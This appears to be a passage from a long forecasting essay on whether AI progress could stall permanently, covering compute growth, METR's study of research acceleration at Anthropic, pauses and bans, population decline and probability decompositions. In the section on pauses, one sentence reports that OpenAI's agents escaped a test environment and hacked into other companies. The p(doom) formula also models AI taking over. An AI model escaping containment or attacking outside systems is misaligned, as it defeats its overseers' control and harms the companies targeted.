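Erdil also assumed that automating all remote work would take at least as much computing power as human brains use, because AI models learn less efficiently than people. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, all the human brains in the world together perform nearly 10²⁵. Nvidia's data-centre chips could together perform 4 × 10²¹ at the end of 2024, about 2,000 times less. Erdil expected AI to have about ten times the computing power of all human brains after 20 years, if the world spent $10 trillion a year on data centres and prices kept falling as they had.

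Revenue growth has increased since April 2025. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the growth of frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and an annual rate of 8x so far in 2026. Part of the rise came from Anthropic's increasing share of the total, because Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI only three- or fourfold. Still, Erdil had expected growth to fall, and it rose for a year and a half.

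Epoch's growth rate for chips also implies an earlier date than Erdil's. At 2.3x a year from the end of 2024, total capacity would match all human brains in early 2034 and reach ten times that in early 2037, about eight years before his date. This assumes the rate holds for more than a decade, and Erdil's main point was that such rates usually don't last.

Neither comparison refutes Erdil. Internet revenue doubled for ten years before it slowed, and a 1992 forecast of the slowdown would have looked just as wrong in 1994. But Erdil never predicted that AI would stop, and expects automation to spread through the economy and eventually cause explosive growth. The essay is one of the best-known arguments for long timelines, yet it argues only for a delay of a decade or two.

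### Why slower growth in inputs isn't a stop

All the limits so far reduce how fast inputs grow. To see what that does to progress, suppose that capability rises by one unit each time effective compute grows tenfold. This is a simplification, but researchers have repeatedly found that model performance improves by roughly steady steps as computation multiplies. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, then

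progress per year = log₁₀ g

If training compute grows 4.4x a year and better algorithms add a factor of 2.25, effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Suppose each tenfold increase raises capability by one unit. If training runs stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would grow 2.25x a year, and capability would still rise by about 0.35 units annually.

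| Yearly growth in effective compute | Units of progress per year | Years to gain one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 4.5x | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| 2.25x | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| 1.4x | 0.15 | 6.8 |
| 1x (no growth) | 0 | Never |

The fourth row shows the progress AI would make if chips kept getting 40% more efficient each year, as they have recently, but electricity supply stopped growing and algorithms stopped improving. AI would still gain a unit roughly every seven years, though an investor might consider that the end of AI. Over 60 years, it would add up to almost nine years of progress at the old speed.

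Erdil objects to treating algorithms as a separate source of progress, because researchers need computation to test their ideas and many important ideas work only in large models. If training runs stopped growing, the 2.25 would probably fall too, perhaps by a lot. Nobody has been able to measure how far it would fall, because computation for research has grown throughout the history of the field.

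Progress can stop entirely only if returns to effective compute vanish or effective compute stops growing. If returns vanished, even a tenfold increase in effective compute would not make models any better, and head-to-head tests would show no gain over several years of rising effective compute. For effective compute to stop growing, chips, efficiency and algorithms would all have to stand still at the same time, because any one of them can keep the total rising.

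In an in-between case, inputs keep growing but by a smaller percentage each year. If the world added the same amount of effective compute every year, equal to today's total, the first unit of progress would take 9 years, the second 90 and the third 900. By 2100 capability would have risen by 1.9 units, less than two years of progress at the present speed. A system from 2100 would be about 0.7 units better than one from 2040, and might or might not win 60% of head-to-head comparisons against it. So a slowdown can become very like permanent stagnation without a hard limit, but only if inputs stop multiplying and instead grow by a fixed amount each year for most of a century.

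### AI as a source of new ideas

Ideas are the input that could change this outlook. Human researchers are scarce and take decades to train, but if AI can do their work, the supply of research labour can grow as fast as the supply of chips, or faster.

The best outside evidence on this comes from METR's study of Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public, and that METR accepts no payment for such work.

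METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's older scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

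METR guessed that AI caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the work that researchers do. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside larger training runs, so if algorithms account for the whole speed-up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Research labour is in turn only one input to better algorithms, because ideas need experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally,

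rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computation for experiments)

then labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas faster, so that after some months they need still more labour just to keep the new pace. Cotra ends at a factor of about ten, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this gives AI too much credit for Anthropic's acceleration. A company whose researchers get more done has good reason to buy more computation for their experiments. In Tadepalli's model, progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research computation to the power 0.45. Tripling both triples progress, but tripling labour alone raises it only 1.8-fold. Once Tadepalli allows for the extra computation, AI's share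 of the speed-up drops below half.

The chance of a stop depends less on the exact share than on what happens when computation stops growing. In both formulas, more labour always helps, even with a fixed number of chips. If so, AI researchers could keep progress going after chips and electricity had levelled off, though each gain would take more work than the last. Alternatively, extra labour may stop helping once there is enough to run all the experiments the chips allow, just as extra drivers are useless once every lorry has one. Erdil leans towards this view and gave only about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for a few months without much growth in computation. METR's doubling doesn't settle the question, because it is far short of tenfold and Anthropic's computation was growing at the same time.

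### A forecast of superhuman researchers in 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, sees METR's estimate as the start of a much larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert it into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Unless someone deliberately slows development, they all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, defined as AI so good that a company would choose it over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

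Simple extrapolations of recent trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The group's own model, restricted to the runs that matched METR's estimate, gave a median date of February 2027.

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 below 4%. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge this and list possible reasons, without reaching a firm conclusion. A model whose forecast was so far off may be wrong in other ways too. The methods also aren't independent, since the largest reason for the update was one redacted study of one company.

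If this forecast is right, a plateau below human level is very unlikely. But we can infer little from it about whether progress will still be going on in 2100, because faster research uses up good ideas faster and reaches every physical limit sooner. A field that makes 50 years of progress in five could reach its ceiling in the 2030s, though few people would call that a dead end.

### Twelve minutes or three days?

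OpenAI has published more about its own research than Anthropic has, and its results are more mixed. In October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Success varied widely with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of training-run monitoring jobs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for the software that runs finished models.

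OpenAI doesn't expect research as a whole to speed up as much as these measures of agents' work rise. The company's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) explains that AI research has many potential bottlenecks, and that people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

The gap Naam found between benchmarks and work inside OpenAI is even larger for the best models of September 2026. Naam calculated from benchmark scores that these models should complete tasks of 26.7 hours, more than three working days, with 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes. Naam argues that the gap exists because benchmarks contain only tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier.

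The gap is smaller at 50% success. Agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI, so their 50% horizon there is probably between two and three hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tests. That is still a large gap, but it is a factor of 15 or 20 rather than 133.

Naam answers several critics, some of whom suggested that Anthropic may simply be far ahead of OpenAI. Others pointed out that some of the tasks may be impossible, which would lower the 80% figure most. If 15% of the tasks researchers hand over are impossible, no agent can succeed more than 85% of the time, even on very short tasks, and the 80% horizon will be tiny however good the agent is. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed doubled in seven months, so that measure doesn't show the slow growth Naam found at 80% success.

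Naam's other objection, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), is that progress gets harder even as better AI speeds up AI research, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

A simple version of the loop shows what that means. Suppose that one unit of progress from other sources lets AI add a further s units, which let it add s² more, and so on. The total is

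1 + s + s² + … = 1 / (1 − s)

as long as s is below 1. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit and the loop can run without outside help. If it has to be 5 to 10 times stronger to get there, s is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and the loop raises progress by only 11 to 25%. METR's estimate for Anthropic, published about six weeks later, points to a considerably larger effect.

Progress can continue with a weak loop, but it still depends on more chips, electricity and money, and will slow when their growth slows. Naam expects AI to improve very fast by the standards of almost any other technology, and warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

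Naam and the AI Futures Project disagree about whether AI will race ahead or merely advance quickly, and neither has data that point to a halt. The most direct evidence of a halt would be a laboratory that multiplied its computation and saw no improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

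## If progress stopped, what could keep it stopped?

AI progress could stop for one reason and stay stopped for another, so a forecaster has to estimate the probability of each separately. For example, a stock-market crash might stop progress in 2031, and a treaty might be what keeps it stopped in 2060.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential risk, a risk of losing humanity or most of its potential. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines permanent stagnation as a future in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. This could happen if civilisation collapsed and never recovered, levelled off far below maturity, or kept collapsing and recovering forever.

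Bostrom's category covers technology as a whole, so it doesn't quite match permanent stagnation in AI. If AI stagnated permanently just below the limit set by physics, humanity might well have reached technological maturity anyway.

A permanent halt is hard to achieve because a single successful restart would end it. Suppose 20 countries could each restart AI development, and each has a 90% chance of never doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them restarts it is only 12%. But their decisions may not be independent, because countries can sign the same treaty, lose the same supplier or suffer the same disaster. A permanent halt probably needs a cause that affects every country at once and doesn't wear off.

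### Five causes outside the laboratory

Each of these causes could stop AI progress even if the technology had much further to go. The past interruptions are only rough parallels.

| Cause of the halt | What would end it | Past interruption | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment crash | New investors or cheaper computation | Fall in technology shares from 2000 | 15 years, though the web kept growing |
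| War that cuts off chips | Peace or new factories elsewhere | American loss of natural rubber in 1942 | Under 3 years |
| Restrictive national law | Repeal or foreign competition | American pause in funding experiments that make viruses more dangerous, from 2014 | 3 years |
| International ban | Withdrawal, cheating or an agreed end | End of above-ground nuclear tests in 1980 | 46 years so far |
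| Civilisational catastrophe | Rebuilding | Loss of writing in Greece around 1200 BC | About 400 years |

The Second Thoughts blog post *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* predicts that an AI crash would resemble the dot-com crash, which was only a minor setback for the web. American technology shares didn't regain their 2000 peak until 2015, but the number of internet users more than doubled between 2000 and 2005. The AI winters are a less comforting precedent. Training a frontier model also costs far more than running a website, so a crash could stop progress at the frontier while people kept using existing models.

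A halt caused by lack of money tends to get easier to end over time. If the price of computation fell by a quarter each year, a training run that cost $200 billion would cost about $11 billion ten years later, and better algorithms would lower that cost further. This assumes other customers keep the chipmakers in business.

War could cut off the supply of advanced chips. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes most of them, and existing chips wear out. When Japan conquered South-East Asia in 1942, the United States lost about 90% of its natural rubber supply, and it built a synthetic rubber industry within three years. Chips are much harder to replace. TSMC needed more than three years to get its first factory in Arizona from groundbreaking to mass production, with help from its engineers in Taiwan and suppliers around the world. Without that help, replacing TSMC's factories could easily take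 a decade, but governments would have strong military reasons to do it.

A national law stops progress at the frontier only if the leading developers are in that country and can't move. Scientific moratoriums have often been short. In 1974 biologists voluntarily stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then resumed them within about a year, after agreeing on safety rules. Bans on cloning human beings have lasted much longer, but few people want a clone, while many companies and armies want better AI.

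International bans have a mixed record. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, but the Soviet Union started again three years later. In 1963 all three signed a treaty that allowed only underground tests. France and China didn't sign it and tested above ground until 1974 and 1980, but no country has done so since. The treaty was unusually easy to keep because other countries can detect an explosion in the atmosphere and governments could go on testing underground. Developers would have to give up much more under an AI ban that left them no such alternative.

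After a civilisational catastrophe, people might want better AI but be unable to build it. Greece lost writing when its palaces fell, and regained it centuries later by adapting the alphabet of the Phoenicians, who had kept theirs. Modern knowledge exists in far more copies, so a loss that complete is hard to imagine without a worldwide disaster. But a partial loss could be enough for a forecast that ends in 2100 to resolve as stagnation. If rebuilding the chip industry took 60 years after a nuclear war in 2040, the forecast would resolve that way even if progress resumed in 2101.

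### Why someone would probably start again

After most kinds of halt, researchers wouldn't have to start from nothing. The basic ideas behind language models are in published papers, and people around the world have downloaded models that will still work if their makers go bankrupt. The hardware would also stay usable for a while after its owners failed. After the dot-com crash, internet companies cheaply bought fibre-optic cables laid by telecommunications companies that had failed, and other companies could buy a bankrupt AI company's data centres in the same way.

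However, the leading laboratories no longer publish their best methods, and some of the skill needed to make advanced chips is known only to the people who make them. In 2000 the United States set out to make more of a secret material for nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank. It had kept few records of the process, and almost all the experts had left. Engineers did relearn how to make it, but they needed most of the decade and a government willing to keep paying.

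Governments and companies would have obvious reasons to pay for better AI, such as profit and military power. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adds a reason for ordinary people. Suppose they can expect to live another 40 years on average, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could cure ageing and raise that to 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, then launching it now still raises life expectancy as long as

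(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The calculation considers only people alive today and takes for granted that ageing has a cure. Many people will reject one or both assumptions. But any ban would have opponents for as long as people were dying of diseases that better AI might cure.

If progress stopped because a method no longer produced improvements, researchers could look for another one. Readers of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, discuss his argument that laboratories are content to scale up current methods while that works, but would all search for a new paradigm once it stopped working. One reader thought companies were already pursuing every available approach, but agreed that researchers wouldn't put their full effort into the search until scaling stopped working. Second Thoughts notes that investors have already put billions of dollars into alternatives.

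This argument is strongest if funding continues after progress stops. If investors left as soon as scaling stopped working, laboratories would have more reason to look for new ideas but less money to test them. A small group might still find one, as researchers did during the AI winters, but nobody can say how long that would take.

### When a pause has no end

The best-known proposals of 2026 for slowing AI down would delay progress without ending it. In July, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (Willison, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary.

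In November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and one of the signers, proposed specific legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and it would let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

One laboratory has already paused on its own. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), so although the pause may have delayed some work, it didn't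 stop progress at the frontier for long.

A pause can last longer than its supporters intended. Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban, or that people could keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. One possible reason is that people give far more weight to immediate drawbacks than to later ones. Someone who has decided to swim may still hesitate at the edge of cold water, and officials might likewise postpone resuming AI development each time the planned date arrived.

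The same thing could happen even if everyone were consistent. Suppose the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, so they personally gain from waiting a few more decades for safer AI. By the time they are old enough to want it sooner, younger people with the same reason to wait will have taken over.

Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, so how long a pause lasts depends largely on who imposes it. If the leading developer pauses alone, its pause ends when a competitor catches up, which would currently take a few months. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it comes from a mass movement that stigmatises superintelligence rather than from officials' technical judgment. A strictly enforced international ban has the greatest chance of becoming permanent, because AI development couldn't continue anywhere.

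Japan's isolation shows why that last condition matters. From the 1630s, its rulers severely restricted foreign trade and contact for more than two centuries. The policy collapsed after American warships arrived in 1853. Under a worldwide ban on AI, there would be no foreign power with better AI to force a change.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a ban of roughly this kind. Their treaty would cover advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms, and it would have no end date. But Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. An 80-year delay would still count as permanent stagnation in a forecast for 2100 that includes deliberate halts.

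A narrower ban would get harder to enforce over time. If it covered only large training runs, researchers could legally keep improving chips and algorithms. Even if the computation needed for a given result halved only every four years, far more slowly than in the recent past, it would fall 32-fold in two decades. A banned system that once needed a huge data centre might then fit in an office building. In Bostrom's extreme case, people could eventually build superintelligence on consumer hardware.

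To keep a ban on AI progress in place, governments would have to control research and chipmaking for generations. Bostrom fears this could lead towards a totalitarian world. Such a regime could silence people who wanted to lift the ban, so it might last long after most people had stopped supporting it.

### Would a shrinking population end innovation?

Progress could also stay stopped without a ban or a disaster, because there were too few people to restart it. In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that the pace of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy. Innovation slows as people use up the easiest ideas, but it speeds up as the world gets richer and more knowledgeable, which makes new ideas easier to look for. Hanson thinks these effects have roughly cancelled out, so the economy has grown at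 a fairly steady percentage rate.

If the population falls and the economy shrinks to half its peak size, people will make at most half as many innovations per year as they did at the peak. Even if growth returned, innovation wouldn't regain its old pace until the economy had regained its old size. It could take longer if people had lost the habit of innovating.

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, reaches a similar result with standard models in which people discover the ideas that drive growth. If the population keeps shrinking, living standards level off while humanity slowly disappears. A simplified version shows why. Let A be the level of technology, and suppose its growth rate is proportional to the number of people, who decline at a rate n:

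growth rate of A at time t = g · exp(−nt)

Here g is the growth rate of A when the decline begins. Added up over all future time, this growth comes to g/n, so A can never rise by more than a factor of exp(g/n). If technology is improving by 2% a year when the population starts shrinking by 1% a year, technology would improve by a factor of about 7.4 (e²) as its growth slowed almost to a stop.

Hanson estimated how much innovation is left in Overcoming Bias' *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* Suppose the world economy doubles every D years until it peaks, and then halves every H years forever. Everything it produces after the peak, over all time, equals what it would have produced in only

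T = D · log₂(1 + H/D)

more years of growth. With a doubling time of 23.9 years and a halving time of 60, T is about 43 years. Hanson put the peak about 30 years away, which leaves roughly 73 years' worth of innovation before a pause that could last for centuries. Halving times of 30 and 120 years give 58 and 92 years' worth.

The world's population may start to shrink sooner than official projections suggest. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) projects a peak of about 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s. But Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056. They think the global birth rate has probably just fallen below the level needed to replace the population.

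Even with the earlier peak, Hanson's argument implies a slowdown this century rather than a halt. If the population peaked at 9 billion in 2056 and immediately began to halve every 60 years, about 5.4 billion people would be alive in 2100, as many as in 1991, when there was still plenty of innovation. The population wouldn't fall to a tenth of its peak until about 2255. One of Hanson's readers also objected that a smaller population would slow innovation but not stop it. Hanson's point is about the very long run, when each year's innovations become tiny compared with everything people have already discovered, so it matters far more for a literal "never" than for a forecast for 2100. AI researchers are also a tiny share of the population, so a shrinking country could keep their number constant if it made this enough of a priority.

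So far, lower birth rates haven't been associated with weaker economies. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) compared countries and US regions over seven decades. According to NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026), countries with one fewer birth per 100 people in 1950 had about 26% higher output per worker in 2020, and their total output was no lower. They also had more patents for labour-saving technology. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a shortage of young workers encourages people to invent such technology. If so, a shrinking world population would increase interest in AI. But the countries they studied could all borrow ideas from a world whose population was still growing, and that source of ideas will shrink once the world's population does.

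Hanson allowed one exception, that cheap human-level AI could replace the missing people, but thought it would be quite a challenge to build it in time. That exception looks much more likely now that AI does part of the research at leading laboratories, which it would continue to do even if models stopped improving. A shrinking population is therefore a greater obstacle to restarting progress if AI stalls before it can replace many researchers.

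### Forecasting the politics

Bans and wars depend on politics, which AI forecasters have predicted less well than technology. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) compares their successes and failures. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents, and was about right on the size of the largest training run of 2024. But he also expected a surge of AI propaganda, which turned out smaller than predicted, and an internet split along ideological lines, which didn't happen. *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, has been roughly on track about the technology. It also predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently.

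Forecasters predicted AI capabilities well largely by extending straight lines on charts. Nardo points out that no such line can show whether the United States and China will negotiate, or whether tension over Taiwan will disrupt the supply of chips.

This is a small record, mostly from one forecaster. The failed political forecasts Nardo lists mainly predicted changes that didn't come or were weaker than expected. They may be only weak evidence against a worldwide ban, because Nardo thinks politics hardly affected AI until mid-2026, and governments may act differently now.

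Because political forecasts have a poor record, estimates of the chance of permanent stagnation should have a wider range, but that record is no reason to move them up or down. Suppose someone puts the chance of a halt at 10%, but can't tell whether a halt would have a 1% or a 30% chance of lasting until 2100. The chance of a halt that lasts until then could be anywhere from 0.1% to 3%, and better data on chips or algorithms would do little to narrow that range.

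## How can the parts be combined into one estimate?

Multiplying the chance of a halt by the chance that it lasts is a small example of decomposition, in which a forecaster splits a hard question into easier ones and then combines the answers. If an outcome requires A, then B, then C, its probability is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

where the vertical bar means "given". Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. A worldwide ban on AI research looks improbable today, for example, but would look much more probable after an AI disaster. A forecaster who puts today's figure into a chain that begins with such a disaster will get an answer that is far too low.

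When several paths lead to the same outcome, the forecaster multiplies along each path and adds the results. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) does this for the risk that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that AI powerful enough to transform the economy arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, and p₃ the chance that its goals are bad for people. If its goals are good, p₄ is the chance that things still go wrong because nobody can correct it. With made-up values of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the path with bad goals contributes 12% and the path with good goals 5.6%, for a total of 17.6%. The two can be added because the AI's goals can't be both good and bad. All four numbers must also cover the same period, since a chance by 2040 can't be multiplied by a chance by 2100.

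### Ten steps to less than one percent

A much-debated decomposition in AI forecasting is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an essay contest. Its authors worked at the drug company GSK and at OpenAI. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less, and took $25 an hour as the limit. They listed ten things that all had to go right by 2043, each conditional on the ones before it:

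| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| Someone invents a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and make them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| No derailment by human regulation | 70% |
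| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% |
| No derailment by war, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The first five multiply to about 1.1%. The chance of avoiding all five derailments is 38%, which brings the total down to 0.4%.

Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2100 at 41%. The other 59% is not a forecast of stagnation, because it includes futures in which AI improves all century but remains too expensive or lacks good enough robots.

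### What critics said, and what they got in reply

Multiplying the probabilities of many stages nearly always produces a small number, just as very detailed scenarios have low probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the error of underestimating a probability this way the "multiple-stage fallacy". For example, in August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump, who went on to win the Republican nomination, roughly a 2% chance of winning it. Silver had listed six stages that Trump had to survive and given each about even odds.

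Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conceded that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is almost bound to give low odds. But the multiplication rule is a theorem, and businesses routinely use it to estimate things like how many visitors to a website will buy something. A few famous failures don't show that the method usually fails. If 0.4% is wrong, the mistake must be in the list of steps or the probabilities assigned to them.

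Correlated steps can be multiplied if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Some readers objected to the multiplication because the steps are correlated, but the estimates were conditional. The 46% for chips and power, for example, was conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, and would have been much lower otherwise. A stronger objection is that the numbers weren't conditional enough. The 30% chance of derailment by war depends heavily on Taiwan's lead in chipmaking, which would probably matter less in a world that had already scaled up chip production massively. Sanders called this a great criticism and agreed that the figure might be too high.

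Strength in one step can also make up for weakness in another. Suppose five quantities vary independently, each following a bell curve. The chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, but the chance that their *sum* is above average is 1 in 2. If AGI depends on something like a sum, so that better algorithms can replace chips, then treating every input as a test to pass makes AGI look much too hard. Sanders replied that they had considered a wide range of computing needs before settling on one probability for the cost step. That answers part of the objection, but the table still has a separate pass-or-fail step for chips and power.

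The most damaging criticism was that the table leaves out paths to AGI. It lists five events that could set back progress toward AGI and none that could restore it. One critic added three: an international race, an economic boom that pours money into AI, and an expensive AGI that helps scientists invent a cheap one. If each has a 5% chance of being enough to produce AGI, the total rises from 0.4% to about 14%. If each has a 1% chance, it rises to about 3%. Sanders agreed that including such events gives much higher numbers and said it was very reasonable to include them.

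### What has happened to the inputs since 2023

None of the ten steps will be settled until 2043 or until someone builds transformative AGI, but there is three and a half years of evidence about some of them.

No war, pandemic, depression or law has derailed AI so far. If the risk of derailment was spread evenly over the 20 years, the chance of avoiding all five derailments has risen from 38% to about 45%. That raises the final estimate only from 0.40% to 0.47%.

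The 60% for algorithms looks low now that frontier AI completes tasks about a work week long. The 40% for fast learning has held up better. It was based on the idea that an AI can't practise millions of times when every attempt happens in the real world. Sanders pointed out that self-driving cars were taking much longer to learn to drive than teenagers do. Frontier AI is still weakest where software can't check the result, which fits this concern.

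The 16% for running costs was the lowest number in the table, so it had the largest effect. It was based on the assumption that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times more than the figure Erdil used. One critic argued that if driving takes even 1% of the brain, a self-driving car should need at least 10¹⁸ operations a second, but existing cars used about 10¹⁴. Sanders thought this a good argument but answered that the cars were brittle and would do badly in a new city. Since then, Waymo's driverless taxis have begun carrying paying passengers in several American cities, which strengthens the critic's case, although Waymo maps each city in detail before it opens there.

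If someone responds to all this by raising algorithms to 90% and running costs to 60%, and uses 45% for the derailments, the product is still only 2.7%. Anyone who thinks the true figure is far higher has to reject the structure of the table, because even generous updates to the numbers leave the product small.

People who think permanent stagnation is very unlikely can make the same mistake. They could argue that it requires investment to collapse, chips to stop improving, algorithms to stall, AI researchers to fail to help, every government to lose interest and every rebel laboratory to fail. If each has a 50% chance, multiplying them gives 1.6%. But a strictly enforced worldwide ban could cause most of these at once, so the estimate needs a separate path for it.

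### Barriers and bans in "AI Survival Stories"

*AI Survival Stories*, a paper by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, uses a shorter chain. It lists four ways for humanity to survive AI. In two of them, AI never becomes extremely powerful, either because scientific barriers prevent it (a "technical plateau") or because humanity bans the research (a "cultural plateau"). "Extremely powerful" means capable of threatening humanity's survival, and the paper considers a period of a few thousand years.

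Cappelen and colleagues raise three challenges to the technical plateau. First, once AI is about as capable as people, it can help to improve AI, and each improvement may speed up the next. Second, AI may not need to surpass human intelligence to be dangerous, because millions of human-level systems in charge of factories and weapons could be enough. The barrier would therefore have to lie at or below the human level. Third, more computation has predictably brought better models so far, which suggests that AI will reach that level. Defenders of a technical plateau answer that scaling can't produce the ability to plan, or that good data will run out. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such problems may matter for the next few decades but hardly for millennia. That reply is weaker against a forecast that ends in 2100.

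A ban faces different obstacles. People don't agree that AI threatens their existence, companies and governments have strong reasons to build it, and each fears that rivals will continue if it stops. Stopping also gets harder as society comes to depend on AI. The philosophers see three ways a ban could still happen. Public debate might persuade governments, as it helped to end slavery. AI systems might persuade people to stop. Or an accident might frighten everyone into agreement, but the small accidents that are likely won't produce a ban, and one big enough to do so is much less likely.

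Cappelen and colleagues then give probabilities for five imaginary people. The last column here combines the two plateaus, as 1 minus the chance that both fail:

| Outlook | Scientific barriers | Ban, if no barriers | Either plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Believer in bans | 5% | 30% | 34% |
| Believer in harmless AI goals | 10% | 20% | 28% |
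| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 19% |

"Optimist" here means optimistic about survival, so the optimists are the ones who expect AI to stall. The paper rejects the strong optimist's numbers as overconfident but doesn't choose among the rest, which range from 19% to 75%. These numbers illustrate the arithmetic and aren't based on data.

They also concern a slightly different outcome from permanent stagnation. The paper would count it as a plateau if AI kept improving forever but stayed below the dangerous level. If AI passed that level and then stopped improving for good, that would be permanent stagnation but not a plateau.

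The order of reasoning also affects the result. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, a reply in the same journal, observes that the paper reverses the usual approach by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then asking what might save us. In the paper's arithmetic, destruction requires all four ways of surviving to fail, which puts it at the end of a long chain of conditions. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put AGI at the end of theirs. A careful forecaster can estimate the probability of an outcome with one chain and the probability of its opposite with another, then check whether the two add up to 1.

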